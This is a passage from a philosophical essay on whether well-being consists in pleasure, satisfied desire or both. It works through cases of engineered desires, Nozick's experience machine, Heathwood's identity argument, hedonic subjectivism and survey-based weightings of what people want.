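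The theory would also allow the reverse. Bob loses his job, breaks his toe and cries himself to sleep after his girlfriend leaves him. On this theory, someone could feel exactly what Bob feels all day, including the despair, and still have a very pleasant time.

A defender might reply that people with different wants would also have different experiences. Amy might wonder which ride had the shortest queue, while someone who wanted to leave would picture being at home. Pallies and Dietz answer that this makes Twin Amy unlikely but possible. The defender could rule her out by claiming that wanting an experience always involves some feeling of attraction. But then all pleasures would share a kind of feeling, and the argument from sunbathing and beer would no longer count against felt-quality theories. The engineer also could not give Ines more pleasure without changing how she felt.

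Felt-quality theorists still have to explain why sunbathing and beer seem so different. Bramble answers that people are poor judges of their own experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes sincerely denying that he is angry about washing the dishes, when his wife can see the anger in his face. Daniel Haybron imagines living with a whining refrigerator and noticing how unpleasant the noise was only when it stops. If people can miss things like these, they may also miss a feeling that all pleasures share. *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure* agrees that the variety of pleasures does not refute felt-quality theories, and argues that the two kinds of theory can be reconciled. A hedonist who wants to avoid the circle could accept a reconciliation only if wanting a feeling did not by itself make it a pleasure.

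### When the numbers move but the feelings do not

Bramble's answer raises a measurement problem. If people often misjudge their own experience, we can't rely on them to tell us how much pleasure a technology gives them. So even though pleasure may be a fixed standard, we will sometimes apply it wrongly.

People may also use a scale differently after a change. Before the implant, Ines rates a typical day at 6 out of 10, where 10 is the joy of reaching a summit. A few years later, she rates a typical day at 8, but by then she barely remembers how a summit felt, and 10 means an afternoon without interruptions. Her score has risen, but she may feel no better than before, or even worse.

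A change in the scale can also hide a real benefit. Suppose Pearce's treatment works, and a man who used to rate his days 6 out of 10 feels much better. If he gets used to this and reserves 10 for something even better, he may go back to answering 6. Researchers who looked only at the scores would conclude that the treatment had failed.

The problem is worse for surveys of life satisfaction. Plant points out that if well-being were simply people's judgement of their own lives, they could achieve the best possible life by changing their standards. Someone could decide that his life was going perfectly because Paris is the capital of France. Happiness is different, because people can't become happy just by wishing to be.

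So it makes sense to ask about feelings instead. In the Day Reconstruction Method, which Plant gives as an example, people divide the previous day into episodes and recall how they felt during each one. They don't have to judge their whole life against a standard, but they still have to remember their feelings and rate each one on a numerical scale. Schwitzgebel's story suggests that we could also ask people close to us, who can sometimes see how we feel better than we can.

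### The experience machine

Even if we could measure Ines's pleasure perfectly, we might suspect that other things also matter to how well her life goes. Nozick designed the experience machine to support that suspicion. In one version, users forget entering the machine, so they never spoil their pleasure by wondering whether it is real. If hedonism is true, no life could be better for them, but many people say they would refuse to enter.

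People may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, reverses the scenario by telling people that their present lives are simulated and offering to unplug them. Anyone who refuses the machine because she values reality should want to leave the simulation. De Brigard's earlier experiments suggested that people are reluctant to give up the life they know, whether it is real or simulated, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard adds that some people may refuse because they dislike risk.

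People may also dislike the machine itself. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared Nozick's offer with less disruptive ones, including an experience pill. Someone who would swallow a pill that gave her false experiences, but wouldn't spend her life in a tank with electrodes attached, objects mostly to the tank.

Some of Nozick's defenders argue that De Brigard's studies are flawed, or that surveys can't test such thought experiments at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses the "expertise objection", that philosophers' judgements about such cases deserve more weight than those of survey participants. But training in philosophy doesn't obviously make anyone less attached to the life she already has. A better reply is that a person can both be attached to her present life and value reality. The experiments make refusals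 weaker evidence against hedonism, but they don't show that reality is worthless to us.

Some philosophers drop the decision to leave one's life and instead compare two lives that feel identical from beginning to end, one lived in reality and the other in a machine. If the real life is better, something other than pleasure must matter. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, objects that this comparison unfairly makes it irrational to choose the machine, and calls this the "Freebie Problem". The real life adds reality without any loss of pleasure, so someone who was 99 per cent sure that only pleasure mattered would still have reason to choose it, in case reality matters too.

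Bramble offers a different defence, that the machine might not give people the greatest pleasures. When a friend or partner doesn't really love us, their behaviour is often slightly wrong. They may be too impatient, or fail to notice when we need comfort. A machine might likewise be unable to reproduce the full pleasures of love over many years. This could be a good reason not to enter a particular machine, but it gives no reason to refuse an imaginary one that reproduces those pleasures perfectly.

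Nozick's argument doesn't apply directly to Ines, because she really is sitting in an armchair and knows it. A hedonist who fully answered Nozick would still have to explain why her loss of the mountains would not matter.

### The replacement pill

Arneson's example of a pill raises that question without involving deception. He imagines being married to Sam, committed to particular friends and relatives, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would raise his subjective well-being by replacing these attachments, so that he wanted only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television.

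Suppose each remaining year of Arneson's life would contain 600 units of pleasure without the pill and 700 with it. A hedonist must say that the pill would make him better off by 100 units a year. Sam's distress would be a moral reason not to take the pill rather than a reason of self-interest, and we could remove that reason by supposing that Sam takes a similar pill. For a hedonist, the marriage contributes to Arneson's own good only through the pleasure it would have given him.

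Bramble could reject the first part of this calculation, because in Bramble's version of hedonism a pleasure adds to the value of a life only if it brings something new. Love, learning and art keep producing new kinds of pleasure, while bodily pleasures soon become repetitive. Bramble uses this to explain why Porky, Feldman's imagined man who happily spends his life having sex with pigs, does not have a very good life. The same reasoning would also count against casual sex, television, and years of the same contentment in an armchair.

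This version of hedonism has odd results. It implies that a woman who enjoys her coffee in exactly the same way every morning gains nothing from it after the first few cups, except that it refreshes her for other things. It also makes Pearce's plan less attractive, because a raised mood that felt the same every day would soon stop adding to well-being by itself.

Bramble's hedonism doesn't protect Arneson's marriage either. In another version of the case, the pill leaves Arneson wanting only to learn about the world, so he abandons everyone he loves and happily reads about science for the rest of his life. Bramble counts learning among the varied pleasures, so if Arneson learned enough, even Bramble's hedonist would have to recommend the pill.

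A hedonist could accept this and say that Arneson is overlooking what he would gain, like a child who refuses to try a food he would love. Critics reply that refusing the pill doesn't frustrate the new desires, because Arneson never has them. But this reply assumes that desires are what matter, whereas a hedonist cares about the pleasure Arneson misses. The child misses something too, even though he never comes to want the food.

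The hedonist can also say that we doubt the pill would work as guaranteed, or that we are imagining someone forcing it on him. Those are good reasons for caution with any real drug, but they don't explain why he might reasonably refuse, out of love for Sam, a pill that was certain to work and that he was free to decline.

John Rawls objected that theories of this kind turn us into "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment for a life with greater overall satisfaction. A hedonist may answer that people would probably enjoy their attachments less if they held them so conditionally, so it is better not to think of them that way. That gives Arneson a reason to be a loyal husband while he is married to Sam, but it doesn't show that he would lose anything if the pill replaced the marriage with something more pleasant.

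Felt-quality hedonism also allows an experience to be good for a person who does not care about it. This seems to violate the second requirement for a combined account, that the standard should respect what each person wants for herself. Hedonists can point out that almost everyone cares about pleasure in general, even if they are sometimes too ill or tired to welcome it. Even an ascetic likes pleasure, which is why he needs self-discipline to give it up. So the hedonist's measure includes something Ines valued before her operation.

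But she valued other things more. She would have put up with years of cold, fear and exhaustion to go on climbing, even if she knew she would enjoy an easier life more. Hedonism gives that preference no weight of its own. Her love of the mountains counts only while it brings her pleasure or makes her miserable to be away from them, so it stops counting once the implant removes it.

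## Can well-being require pleasure and desire together?

On a desire account, an engineer can benefit Ines just by installing a strong enough wish, while on a pleasure account, her love of the mountains has no weight of its own. We could avoid both results by holding that something benefits a person only if she both wants and enjoys it. An implant that made Ines want to sit in the armchair would then benefit her only if she enjoyed sitting there, and one that made sitting pleasant would benefit her only if she wanted to sit. But an implant could make her both want and enjoy sitting there, which would meet both conditions.

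Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, uses "joint necessity" for the view that there is a single good with two conditions, both of which must be met. If pleasure and getting what one wants were instead separate goods, either could benefit a person without the other. Most philosophers who have defended a joint necessity view combine an attitude, such as enjoyment, with objective value. But Woodard points out that both conditions could be attitudes, so that well-being consists of "getting what you want and enjoying it".

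### The lower of two scores

Suppose we score each thing in a person's life on how strongly she wants it and how much she enjoys it, then count only the lower of the two scores. The numbers below are invented.

| | Strength of desire | Enjoyment | Counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craved but not enjoyed | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Enjoyed but unwanted | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ordinary case | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Both engineered | 10 | 10 | 10 |

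Parfit's addict, who craves an injection that gives her no pleasure, belongs in the first row. Dinner with a friend might belong in the third.

We can apply the rule to Ines with the numbers used earlier if we pretend that desire and pleasure share a scale. She wants her life in the mountains with a strength of 8 and gets 5 units of pleasure from it, so it counts for 5. After an implant that makes her want the armchair with a strength of 9 but gives her only 3 units of pleasure, her life counts for 3, and it would still count for 3 if the desire were twice as strong. But if the implant also raises her pleasure to 6, her life counts for 6, and the rule implies that she is better off than before the implant.

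Multiplying the two scores would also give zero in the first two rows, without requiring a common scale. But it would protect Ines less well. Her life in the mountains would score 40, and the armchair with 3 units of pleasure would score 27. The engineer could reverse the ranking by raising the strength of her wish to 14, which would bring the armchair to 42.

Even under the lower-of-two rule, increasing only a person's desire can raise her well-being a little. In the ordinary case, raising the desire from 6 to 10 raises the total from 6 to 7, because the person already enjoyed the thing more than she wanted it. The rule also doesn't count it as bad when desire outgrows enjoyment, as it did for the drinkers whose desire for alcohol grew while their liking stayed the same.

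### Are the two zeros right?

Assigning zero value to things that people want but don't enjoy is plausible in some cases. The philosopher Richard Kraut imagines a man who hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. Woodard adds that the man gets no pleasure from it. His success doesn't seem to do him any good.

A real example is harder for the rule to handle. Parfit mentions that near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. If Freud got no enjoyment from thinking clearly, the rule scores his clear thinking at zero, however much he wanted it. Yet many people would say that his last months went better because he spent them as he wished. A defender of the rule could reply that he probably took some satisfaction in thinking, even while in great pain. That may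 be true of Freud, but we can easily imagine someone who took none.

The enjoyment might also come later. The philosopher Robert Adams describes a woman who swims the English Channel, spends most of the crossing cold, tired and anxious, and savours the achievement afterwards. It seems reasonable to say she enjoyed the swim. The same reasoning would apply to Ines, since a climber may be frightened on the mountain and delighted about the climb for years afterwards. But it is unclear how late the enjoyment can come and still count.

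The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to assigning zero value to things that people enjoy but don't want. He imagines that Ajay starts having especially pleasant dreams every night, while the rest of his life stays the same. Ajay wasn't pursuing these dreams, but they seem to make his life slightly better.

A defender could say that Ajay wants the dreams once they begin. Heathwood makes a similar point with the example of a surprise massage. He wasn't thinking about a massage when his wife began rubbing his shoulders, but he would have said yes at once if she had asked whether to continue. If people always want what they are enjoying, nothing belongs in the second row of the table. Heathwood goes further and argues that pleasure and satisfied desire are fundamentally the same thing.

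### Heathwood's argument that the two accounts are one

The argument has three premises.

1. The best preference account counts only what a person wants for its own sake, at the time she wants it, and only if she believes she has it.
2. The best form of hedonism counts a person's being pleased, for its own sake, that something is so.
3. To be pleased that something is so is simply to want it to be so, for its own sake, while believing that it is.
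4. So the best preference account and the best form of hedonism are the same theory.

The first premise requires belief in order to deal with desires for remote things. Shelly Kagan imagines a lover of prime numbers who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the unrestricted preference account implies that his life goes better, though he will never find out. Parfit's traveller, who never learns that the sick stranger recovered, raises the same problem. Neither man benefits if a desire counts only when he believes that it has come true. The benefit equals the strength of the desire, and we subtract the strength of any desire that the person believes is frustrated.

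For the second premise, Heathwood considers a person who wants peace and quiet instead of pleasant sensations, gets exactly that, and is entirely content. A hedonist who counted only sensations would have to say she isn't very well off. It seems better to count her being pleased that her life is quiet. This kind of pleasure is an attitude towards a fact, and Heathwood follows Fred Feldman in using it to explain pleasant sensations too. A massage is pleasant because the person is pleased to feel the pressure, and some masochists are pleased to feel sensations that would pain most people.

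The third premise links pleasure to desire. A person can be pleased about getting what she wanted even if she didn't get it. Al Gore, for example, was delighted for a time about winning an election that he had not won. But being pleased does seem to require belief, because nobody can be pleased about winning an election she thinks she lost. Being pleased about something might therefore consist only of wanting it and believing that one has it.

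One objection is that people often get what they wanted and don't enjoy it. Heathwood once wanted Froot Loops, a sweet cereal he had loved as a child, and hated the first mouthful. He replies that he stopped wanting the cereal as soon as he tasted it, so he never wanted it while believing he had it. He also gets no pleasure from flossing his teeth, although he wants to floss and knows he is doing it. But he wants to floss only for the sake of his teeth, and the premise covers only things people want for their own sake.

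If the argument works, requiring both pleasure and desire adds nothing to requiring either one. The case in the first row of the table would be impossible for anyone who wanted a thing for its own sake and knew she had it. Suppose Ines has a desire of strength 9 to spend her days in an armchair, and knows that she is doing so. By the third premise, she is pleased about it with a strength of 9, even if the sensations of sitting are dull. The engineer would therefore produce the pleasure just by installing the desire.

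### Which premise should a critic attack?

Some critics object to the first premise. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that a person must actually have what they want and be aware of having it, not merely believe they have it. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that someone who wanted only to feel satisfied could get that feeling from an experience machine, and lists Heathwood's view as a hybrid of this kind.

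This is a serious objection to the resulting theory, but it doesn't distinguish pleasure from desire. Heathwood notes that one could add a truth requirement to both accounts. A preference theorist would give more weight to satisfactions based on true beliefs, and a hedonist would give more weight to pleasures taken in real things. The two would still count the same states in the same amounts. We could also change both accounts in parallel if we decided that only attitudes towards whole lives mattered.

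A critic who wants to keep the two accounts apart should therefore attack the third premise. Smithies offers a counterexample in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. Barbara once loved watching bossaball, an unusual sport, and has finally found a bar showing it. She is depressed, though she doesn't know it, and feels completely numb. She still asks the bartender not to change the channel. She wants to watch the game and knows she is watching it, but she isn't pleased.

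In Smithies's story, Barbara keeps watching the game because she hopes to start enjoying it. Heathwood could reply that she wants to watch only as a means to enjoyment, just as he flosses only for the sake of his teeth. We can change the example to avoid this reply. Suppose another woman has wanted for twenty years, for its own sake, to see her town's team win the championship. She is in the stadium when it happens, but because of her depression, she feels nothing. It would be strange to insist that she has stopped wanting the team to win, or that she is pleased without feeling it.

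Heathwood could say that only genuine attraction counts, and that the woman in the stadium is not genuinely attracted to the victory. Smithies anticipates a reply like this. If attraction is a tendency to feel pleasure, a depressed person may still have it, since her depression only stops the tendency from taking effect. If attraction instead requires that she feel pleasure whenever she thinks she has what she wants, the third premise becomes trivial, because pleasure is then part of the definition of desire.

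A definition of that kind can't explain what pleasure is. It could still be part of a reasonable theory of well-being, on which only desires that bring felt pleasure count. But that theory would have to treat pleasure as separate from desire, and the engineer could no longer create pleasure just by strengthening a desire.

### Explaining desire by pleasure

Smithies also proposes reversing Heathwood's explanation, so that pleasure explains desire. On this view, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining that it will happen, or displeasure when imagining that it won't. The more pleasure a person is disposed to feel, the stronger her desire.

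Smithies refers to imagining because some desires disappear once a person believes they will be fulfilled. Charlotte wants to watch bossaball again, but only because she doesn't know whether she ever will. She would lose interest if she found out either way, so she wouldn't be pleased to learn that she was going to see a game. But she enjoys imagining one now, and this seems to be enough for her to want it.

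On this theory, motivation alone is not desire. Smithies discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who feels driven to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want music or news and takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. Smithies concludes that the man doesn't want to turn the radios on and has no reason to. The rats that kept returning to the electrified rod would be in much the same position if they took no pleasure in the prospect. A drug that doubled someone's urge to gamble would not double her desire to gamble unless it also made gambling twice as pleasant to imagine.

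The theory classifies some ordinary cases in surprising ways. Smithies says that a man who walks a long way in the hot sun to buy beer, and takes no pleasure in any part of the walk, wants the beer but doesn't want to walk. The theory also implies that someone who does her duty without any pleasure in the thought of it doesn't want to do it. People sometimes talk like this ("I don't want to, but I have to"). Still, a preference theorist may reasonably count a person's sense of duty among her preferences.

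Smithies's theory leaves more room for a joint requirement than Heathwood's does, because people can enjoy imagining something that they wouldn't enjoy having. An app might make people daydream happily about owning a watch that they would hardly notice once they were wearing it. They would want the watch, even in Smithies's sense, but they wouldn't enjoy it, so the lower-of-two rule would give the watch a score close to zero.

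### Hedonic subjectivism

*A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) gives the most developed recent proposal of this kind, based on the idea of taking pleasure in something. According to hedonic subjectivism, a person's attitude towards a thing makes it good for her exactly when she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her exactly when she is disposed to take displeasure in it. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares merely caused someone pleasant feelings, she would not be taking pleasure in the flares.

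Pallies imagines three violinists playing at a party. Newbie expects the guests to ignore her and would be thrilled if they listened. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Paycheck only wants the money. All three are so absorbed in the music that they never find out whether anyone is listening.

| | If the guests listen | If the guests ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie | Very good for her | Makes little difference |
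| Diva | Makes little difference | Very bad for her |
| Paycheck | Makes little difference | Makes little difference |

Newbie and Diva both prefer to have the guests' attention, so a preference account based only on what they prefer would leave out the difference between them. Pallies explains that difference by the pleasure Newbie would take in getting the attention and the displeasure Diva would take in not getting it.

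Pallies takes from hedonism the idea that pleasure and displeasure explain why such different things can be good or bad for people, and from the preference account the idea that the things themselves matter. On this view, Newbie is better off if the guests really are listening, even though she feels the same either way. A hedonist can't agree, because in hedonism the attention is good only if it causes pleasure. A hedonist who gave extra weight to pleasures taken in real things could say that Newbie's pleasure was worth more, but would still deny that the attention was good for her in itself. Pallies's view also gives a reason to stay out of the experience machine, since most of the things its users take pleasure in don't exist.

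Hedonic subjectivism matches the first row of the table. Like Parfit, Pallies denies that an addict benefits from satisfying cravings for a drug that she enjoys neither taking nor thinking about. Pallies also denies that approval without pleasure benefits a person. In one example, Eva has believed since childhood that walking to work through the park is good for her, and she values these walks, but nothing about them pleases her. If she gradually stopped valuing them, she would not seem to lose anything.

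But the view conflicts with the second row. If someone takes pleasure in a thing, it is good for her whether or not she wanted it, and Pallies thinks the pleasure is also good in itself. So desire counts only alongside pleasure, which can count on its own. This fits Hooker's judgement about Ajay's dreams and seems more plausible than strictly requiring both.

The view has other problems. David Chalmers describes "Vulcans", conscious beings who never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant but still want to advance science and help others. Pallies has to deny that the Vulcans' attitudes make achieving these goals good for them, and challenges Chalmers to say what it would feel like for a Vulcan to care. That is a fair question about imaginary beings, but the same verdict is harder to accept about a woman who has permanently lost the ability to feel pleasure but remains devoted to her children.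 Pallies could say that her children's success is objectively good for her, since the theory covers only the part of well-being that depends on attitudes. If she had merely become depressed, she might still be disposed to take pleasure in them.

On this view, taking pleasure in the thought of something also seems to be enough. People who daydreamed happily about the watch would benefit from owning it, at least until they were disappointed. The lower-of-two rule is stricter about such cases if we score only enjoyment of the thing itself.

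### An implant that supplies both

Requiring both pleasure and desire limits what an intervention can achieve by raising only one, but counts in favour of an intervention that raises both. If Ines's implant makes her long for the armchair, enjoy imagining it, and love every hour she spends in it, she satisfies Heathwood's conditions and Pallies's. Under the lower-of-two rule, she might score 10, twice her score in the mountains. The desire machine, whose user approves of everything and enjoys it, is an extreme case of raising both.

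We can't fix this by distrusting every intervention that raises both pleasure and desire. Treating a patient's depression might raise her pleasure and desire scores for seeing her friends from 0 to 6, and most people would call that a recovery. We can't tell from the scores alone why Ines's case is different.

One response is to add a condition about what is worth wanting. Parfit suggests something like this at the end of his appendix, without endorsing it. Some hedonists ask whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. They answer no and conclude that all the value lies in the enjoyment. Parfit objects that this argument assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Enjoying knowledge might be worth a great deal even if knowledge without enjoyment, and the enjoyment of many other things, were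 worth nothing.

Parfit describes a composite view on which well-being consists of having knowledge, engaging in rational activity, loving and being loved, and being aware of beauty, while strongly wanting just these things. He mentions both wanting and pleasure, and Woodard finds it unclear whether he means enjoying good things, satisfying a desire for them, or enjoying the satisfaction of such a desire. The last reading would require a good thing, a desire for it, and enjoyment of that desire's satisfaction, all together.

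*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains why combinations like this attract philosophers. The condition on worth excludes desires for things that aren't good for people, and the condition on attitudes keeps the theory from being too alienating. We can add a third score for worth and count the lowest of the three. If life in the mountains has a worth of 7 and life in the armchair a worth of 2, Ines scores 5 in the mountains and 2 in the armchair, even if the implant raises her desire and enjoyment to 10.

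The engineer could respond by choosing a worthier object. An implant that made Ines love and enjoy mathematics might score 10 for desire, 10 for enjoyment and 9 for worth. By this rule, she would be far better off than in the mountains, though she would still have lost her attachment to climbing. A condition on worth protects people from being made to love trivial things, but not from having their attachments replaced.

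Counting only the lowest score can also override people's harmless tastes. Woodard discusses Heathwood's example of rewarding a friend who would be ecstatic to hear Madonna but would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis. Suppose the Madonna concert scores 9 for desire and enjoyment but 4 for worth, and the Miles Davis concert scores 5 for desire and enjoyment but 10 for worth. The lowest scores are 4 for Madonna and 5 for Miles Davis, so you should send your friend to hear Miles Davis. Woodard points out that a theorist could avoid this by giving enjoyment priority over worth. But the more priority enjoyment has, the more easily an engineer can outweigh the armchair's low worth.

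The other response is to add a condition about where the attitudes came from. Excluding all engineered attitudes would rule out the depressed patient's evenings with her friends along with Ines's armchair. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, argues that artificially aroused desires are no real problem for a preference account. Satisfying such a desire may still be bad for a person overall if it leads to more frustration later. This would count against an advertisement that made people want a car they couldn't afford, but not against Ines's armchair, which she can easily afford.

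We could narrow the condition to exclude engineered attitudes only if the person didn't want to acquire them. This separates the two cases, since the patient hoped to care about her friends again, while Ines had no wish to love an armchair. But whether the new attitudes count would then depend on what the person wanted before the change. If someone refused a treatment because depression had convinced her that nothing could help, and a doctor treated her anyway, the narrower condition would imply that she gained nothing from her recovery.

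If we add either condition, we can still use the original combination to identify interventions that make people crave what they don't enjoy, or leave them contented with things they don't care about. But to distinguish Ines's implant from the patient's treatment, we would need more than pleasure and desire. We would also be relying on a view about what is worth wanting or about who may change what a person wants.

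## Can pleasure and preference count separately and be weighed?

If well-being requires pleasure and desire together, Ajay's pleasant dreams do him no good, and nor did Freud's clear thinking if he got no enjoyment from it. We can avoid both results by treating pleasure and satisfied preference as separate goods, each of which improves a life even without the other. The simplest account of this kind is a weighted sum:

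W = aP + bS

W is a person's well-being, P is her pleasure minus her displeasure, and S is how far she gets what she prefers. The weights a and b, both positive, set how much each good counts. Ajay's dreams raise P and Freud's thinking raised S, so both men count as better off.

The sum gives less protection than the lower-of-two rule against an engineer who changes only what a person wants. Suppose both weights are 0.5. Ines's life in the mountains, with 5 units of pleasure and a desire of strength 8, scores 6.5. An implant that makes her want the armchair with a strength of 9, but gives her only 3 units of pleasure, brings her to 6.0 by her new preferences. The engineer could turn this loss into a gain by raising the strength of the new desire to 11, which would bring her to 7.0. Under the lower-of-two rule, the stronger desire would make no difference.

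Another argument for two goods doesn't depend on cases like Ajay's. In *Pluralism About Well-Being* (2014), Lin observes that whenever a person feels a pleasure, her life goes better in one respect at exactly the times she feels it. Lin argues that this is possible only if some basic good can benefit her only while she is feeling pleasure, and that there must be another basic good that can benefit people at other times. The argument doesn't identify the second good, which could be knowledge or friendship instead of satisfied preference. In *The Subjective List Theory of Well-Being* (2016), Lin defends a list on which every basic good involves the person's own favourable attitudes. Satisfied preference clearly qualifies, but pleasure does so only if enjoying something involves favouring it, which felt-quality theorists may deny.

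### Does the sum count pleasure twice?

Pleasure may seem to enter the formula twice, since people want it. Suppose a man wants nothing except pleasure, so that S always equals P. His well-being is then (a + b)P. With both weights at 0.5, 3 more units of pleasure make him better off by 3, while a woman who feels the same pleasure but doesn't care about it gains only 1.5. If almost everyone were like the man, S would add almost no information to P, and the account would in effect be hedonism.

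People usually, but not always, prefer what they expect to make them happier. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, guesses that his own selfish preferences match what would feel best about 90 per cent of the time. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. They asked which of two options people would choose and which they expected to make them happier or more satisfied with life. In one scenario, a job paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 and allowed about six. On average, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time.

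The disagreements were systematic, and they were most common in scenarios that resembled what the students considered important decisions in their own lives. When one option paid more, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier. Their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain what they chose, although expected happiness or satisfaction was by far the best single predictor.

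Even the 83 per cent is weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. A mother who wants her daughter to be safe, purely for the daughter's sake, will also be happier if her daughter is safe. Her choice matches her expected happiness, but she isn't choosing for the sake of happiness. *Does the conflict between cardinal utility and ordinal preferences just keep on getting worse?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a mother who checks her phone every three minutes for news that her daughter is home. This may not make her any happier, but it is hard to call it a mistake. The post also suggests that wanting and happiness diverge further as people get richer. If rice were the only thing anyone could buy, people would want it and enjoy it. With more money, they can travel or raise a family without expecting to be happier for it. These examples are not measurements,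 but they fit the finding about important decisions.

A defender of the sum could also accept some double counting. Perhaps a pleasure that someone wants is better for her than one she is indifferent to, because it is good in two ways. Or the defender could avoid double counting by leaving desires for pleasure out of S.

*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) outlines a test that could measure how much pleasure and preference satisfaction overlap. Suppose people would give up 5 points of health for a small gain in pleasure, and 6 points for a small gain in getting what they want. If the two are distinct, people should give up about 11 points for both gains together. If they would give up only 8, the gains overlap by 3. The researchers designed this test for survey questions such as "life satisfaction" and have not applied it to pleasure and preference.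 If Heathwood is right that the two are the same, both gains together should be worth no more than either gain alone.

### Weights from people's own trade-offs

*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* mainly aims to find weights without leaving them to philosophers or officials. The authors list 136 aspects of well-being, from health to freedom of speech. They would measure a person's level of each aspect, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. Each weight is a marginal utility, which is how much a small gain in that aspect is worth compared with small gains in the others.

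To estimate the weights, the researchers gave 4,608 Americans 30 imaginary choices each. The two options in a choice differed in two, three, four or six aspects. For example, one option might offer "much higher" health and the other "slightly higher" financial security, with everything else the same. A computer picked the aspects at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one influenced people's choices.

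In choices about their own lives, people gave the most weight to the overall well-being of themselves and their families, followed by their families' happiness, their own health, and being a good person who lives by their own values. Life satisfaction came 11th out of 108 aspects, and "how happy you feel" came 39th. Social status and power over other people ranked at the bottom. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people's answers partly reflected the preferences they would like to have. If so, the survey measured some higher-order preferences along with ordinary ones.

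A later survey, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), used finer measurements. Its 896 participants rated their current levels of 126 aspects of well-being from 0 to 100, then made 574,282 choices between small changes, such as 4 more points of one aspect or 5 more of another. Among parents, one extra point for their children's health was worth about 67 points of an average aspect. A point of happiness or life satisfaction was worth only about 1.6 to 2 points. The participants worked on an online job platform and were not typical of Americans, and some may have been embarrassed to admit wanting status. But the researchers found that such embarrassment could explain only about 15 per cent of the variation between aspects.

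These results suggest that hedonism leaves out a lot of what people care about, but they don't provide values for a and b. None of the aspects is "getting what you prefer", because the researchers treat every aspect as something people may prefer. Pleasure has a weight in their index only because people want it. If an implant made Ines indifferent to pleasure, the weight of pleasure in her index would fall to zero, but her pleasure would still count in the weighted sum. To find a and b, researchers would have to ask people to trade pleasure directly against getting the other things they want.

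The weights also hold only for lives close to the one a person already has. The 2012 paper therefore recommends repeating the survey regularly, as governments do with price surveys. For larger changes, it assumes that the more people have of one thing, the less of something else they would give up to get more of it. Under that assumption, a person is worse off if her index falls when calculated with her old weights, but she may be better or worse off if it rises. This test also requires that her underlying preferences stay the same, and a motivational intervention changes them.

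### How the circle returns through the weights

Marta, an invented historian, is halfway through a long, difficult book. A drug would make her days much more pleasant, but she would probably abandon the book. It would also change how much she cares about pleasure compared with getting the other things she wants. She now gives pleasure a weight of 0.2 and preference satisfaction a weight of 0.8, and the drug would reverse these weights.

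| | Pleasure | Preference satisfaction | Total with her old weights | Total with her new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as she is | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Takes the drug | 8 | 3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

She should refuse the drug by her old weights but take it by her new ones. All the preference scores in the table use the preferences she had before the drug, so this reversal doesn't depend on whether she still wants to finish the book. A theorist who had decided which preferences to count would therefore still have to decide which weights to use.

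The drug scores higher whenever the weight on pleasure is above 5/9, or about 0.56. If we average Marta's old and new weights, each good gets 0.5, and staying scores higher, by 6.0 to 5.5. But as with averaging over selves, a stronger drug could change the result. If it made her care only about pleasure, the average weight on pleasure would be 0.6, and the drug would score higher, by 6.0 to 5.6.

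Survey researchers might at least notice that something unusual had happened to Marta. Benjamin and colleagues found that people who have less of an aspect of well-being often place more value on a small increase in it. People in poor health, for example, value a small improvement in health more. They attribute this to differences in what people are able to get. Where people instead differ in their tastes, those who have more of something may also value it more. After taking the drug, Marta would have more pleasure and give it more weight, as we would expect if her tastes had changed. That would be a reason to distrust her new weights when judging the drug, but her old ones might be worse if she had learned from years of anxiety about the book to ignore her own misery.

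### Fixing the weights on moral grounds

The drug couldn't change the weights if we settled them in advance for moral reasons. Tomasik explores one way to do this, by giving extra weight to the parts of the brain that register pleasure and pain. He compares a decision to an election in which different brain systems vote for different actions. It usually makes little difference whether we count the individual votes or only the outcome. If 55 per cent of the votes are for staying up to answer a comment and 45 per cent for going to sleep, the person has only a weak preference for staying up.

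Counting the votes matters when the systems that control behaviour override the hedonic ones. Tomasik imagines a pig whose strongest desire is to be tortured, although the torture causes it agony and no pleasure. This could happen if the signal from its emotional centre changed from negative to positive on the way to its motivational centre. Tomasik would give most weight to what the pig feels and stop the torture. He doesn't propose exact numbers, but if the hedonic systems cast 40 votes against the torture and the other systems cast 60 for it, counting hedonic votes double would make the total 80 to 60 against.

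Tomasik gives two main reasons for this view. First, people often misjudge how much they will like something, so their response to the actual experience should count for more than their prediction. Second, a person's choices come from competing systems within them, and we should care about the systems that lose as well as those that win.

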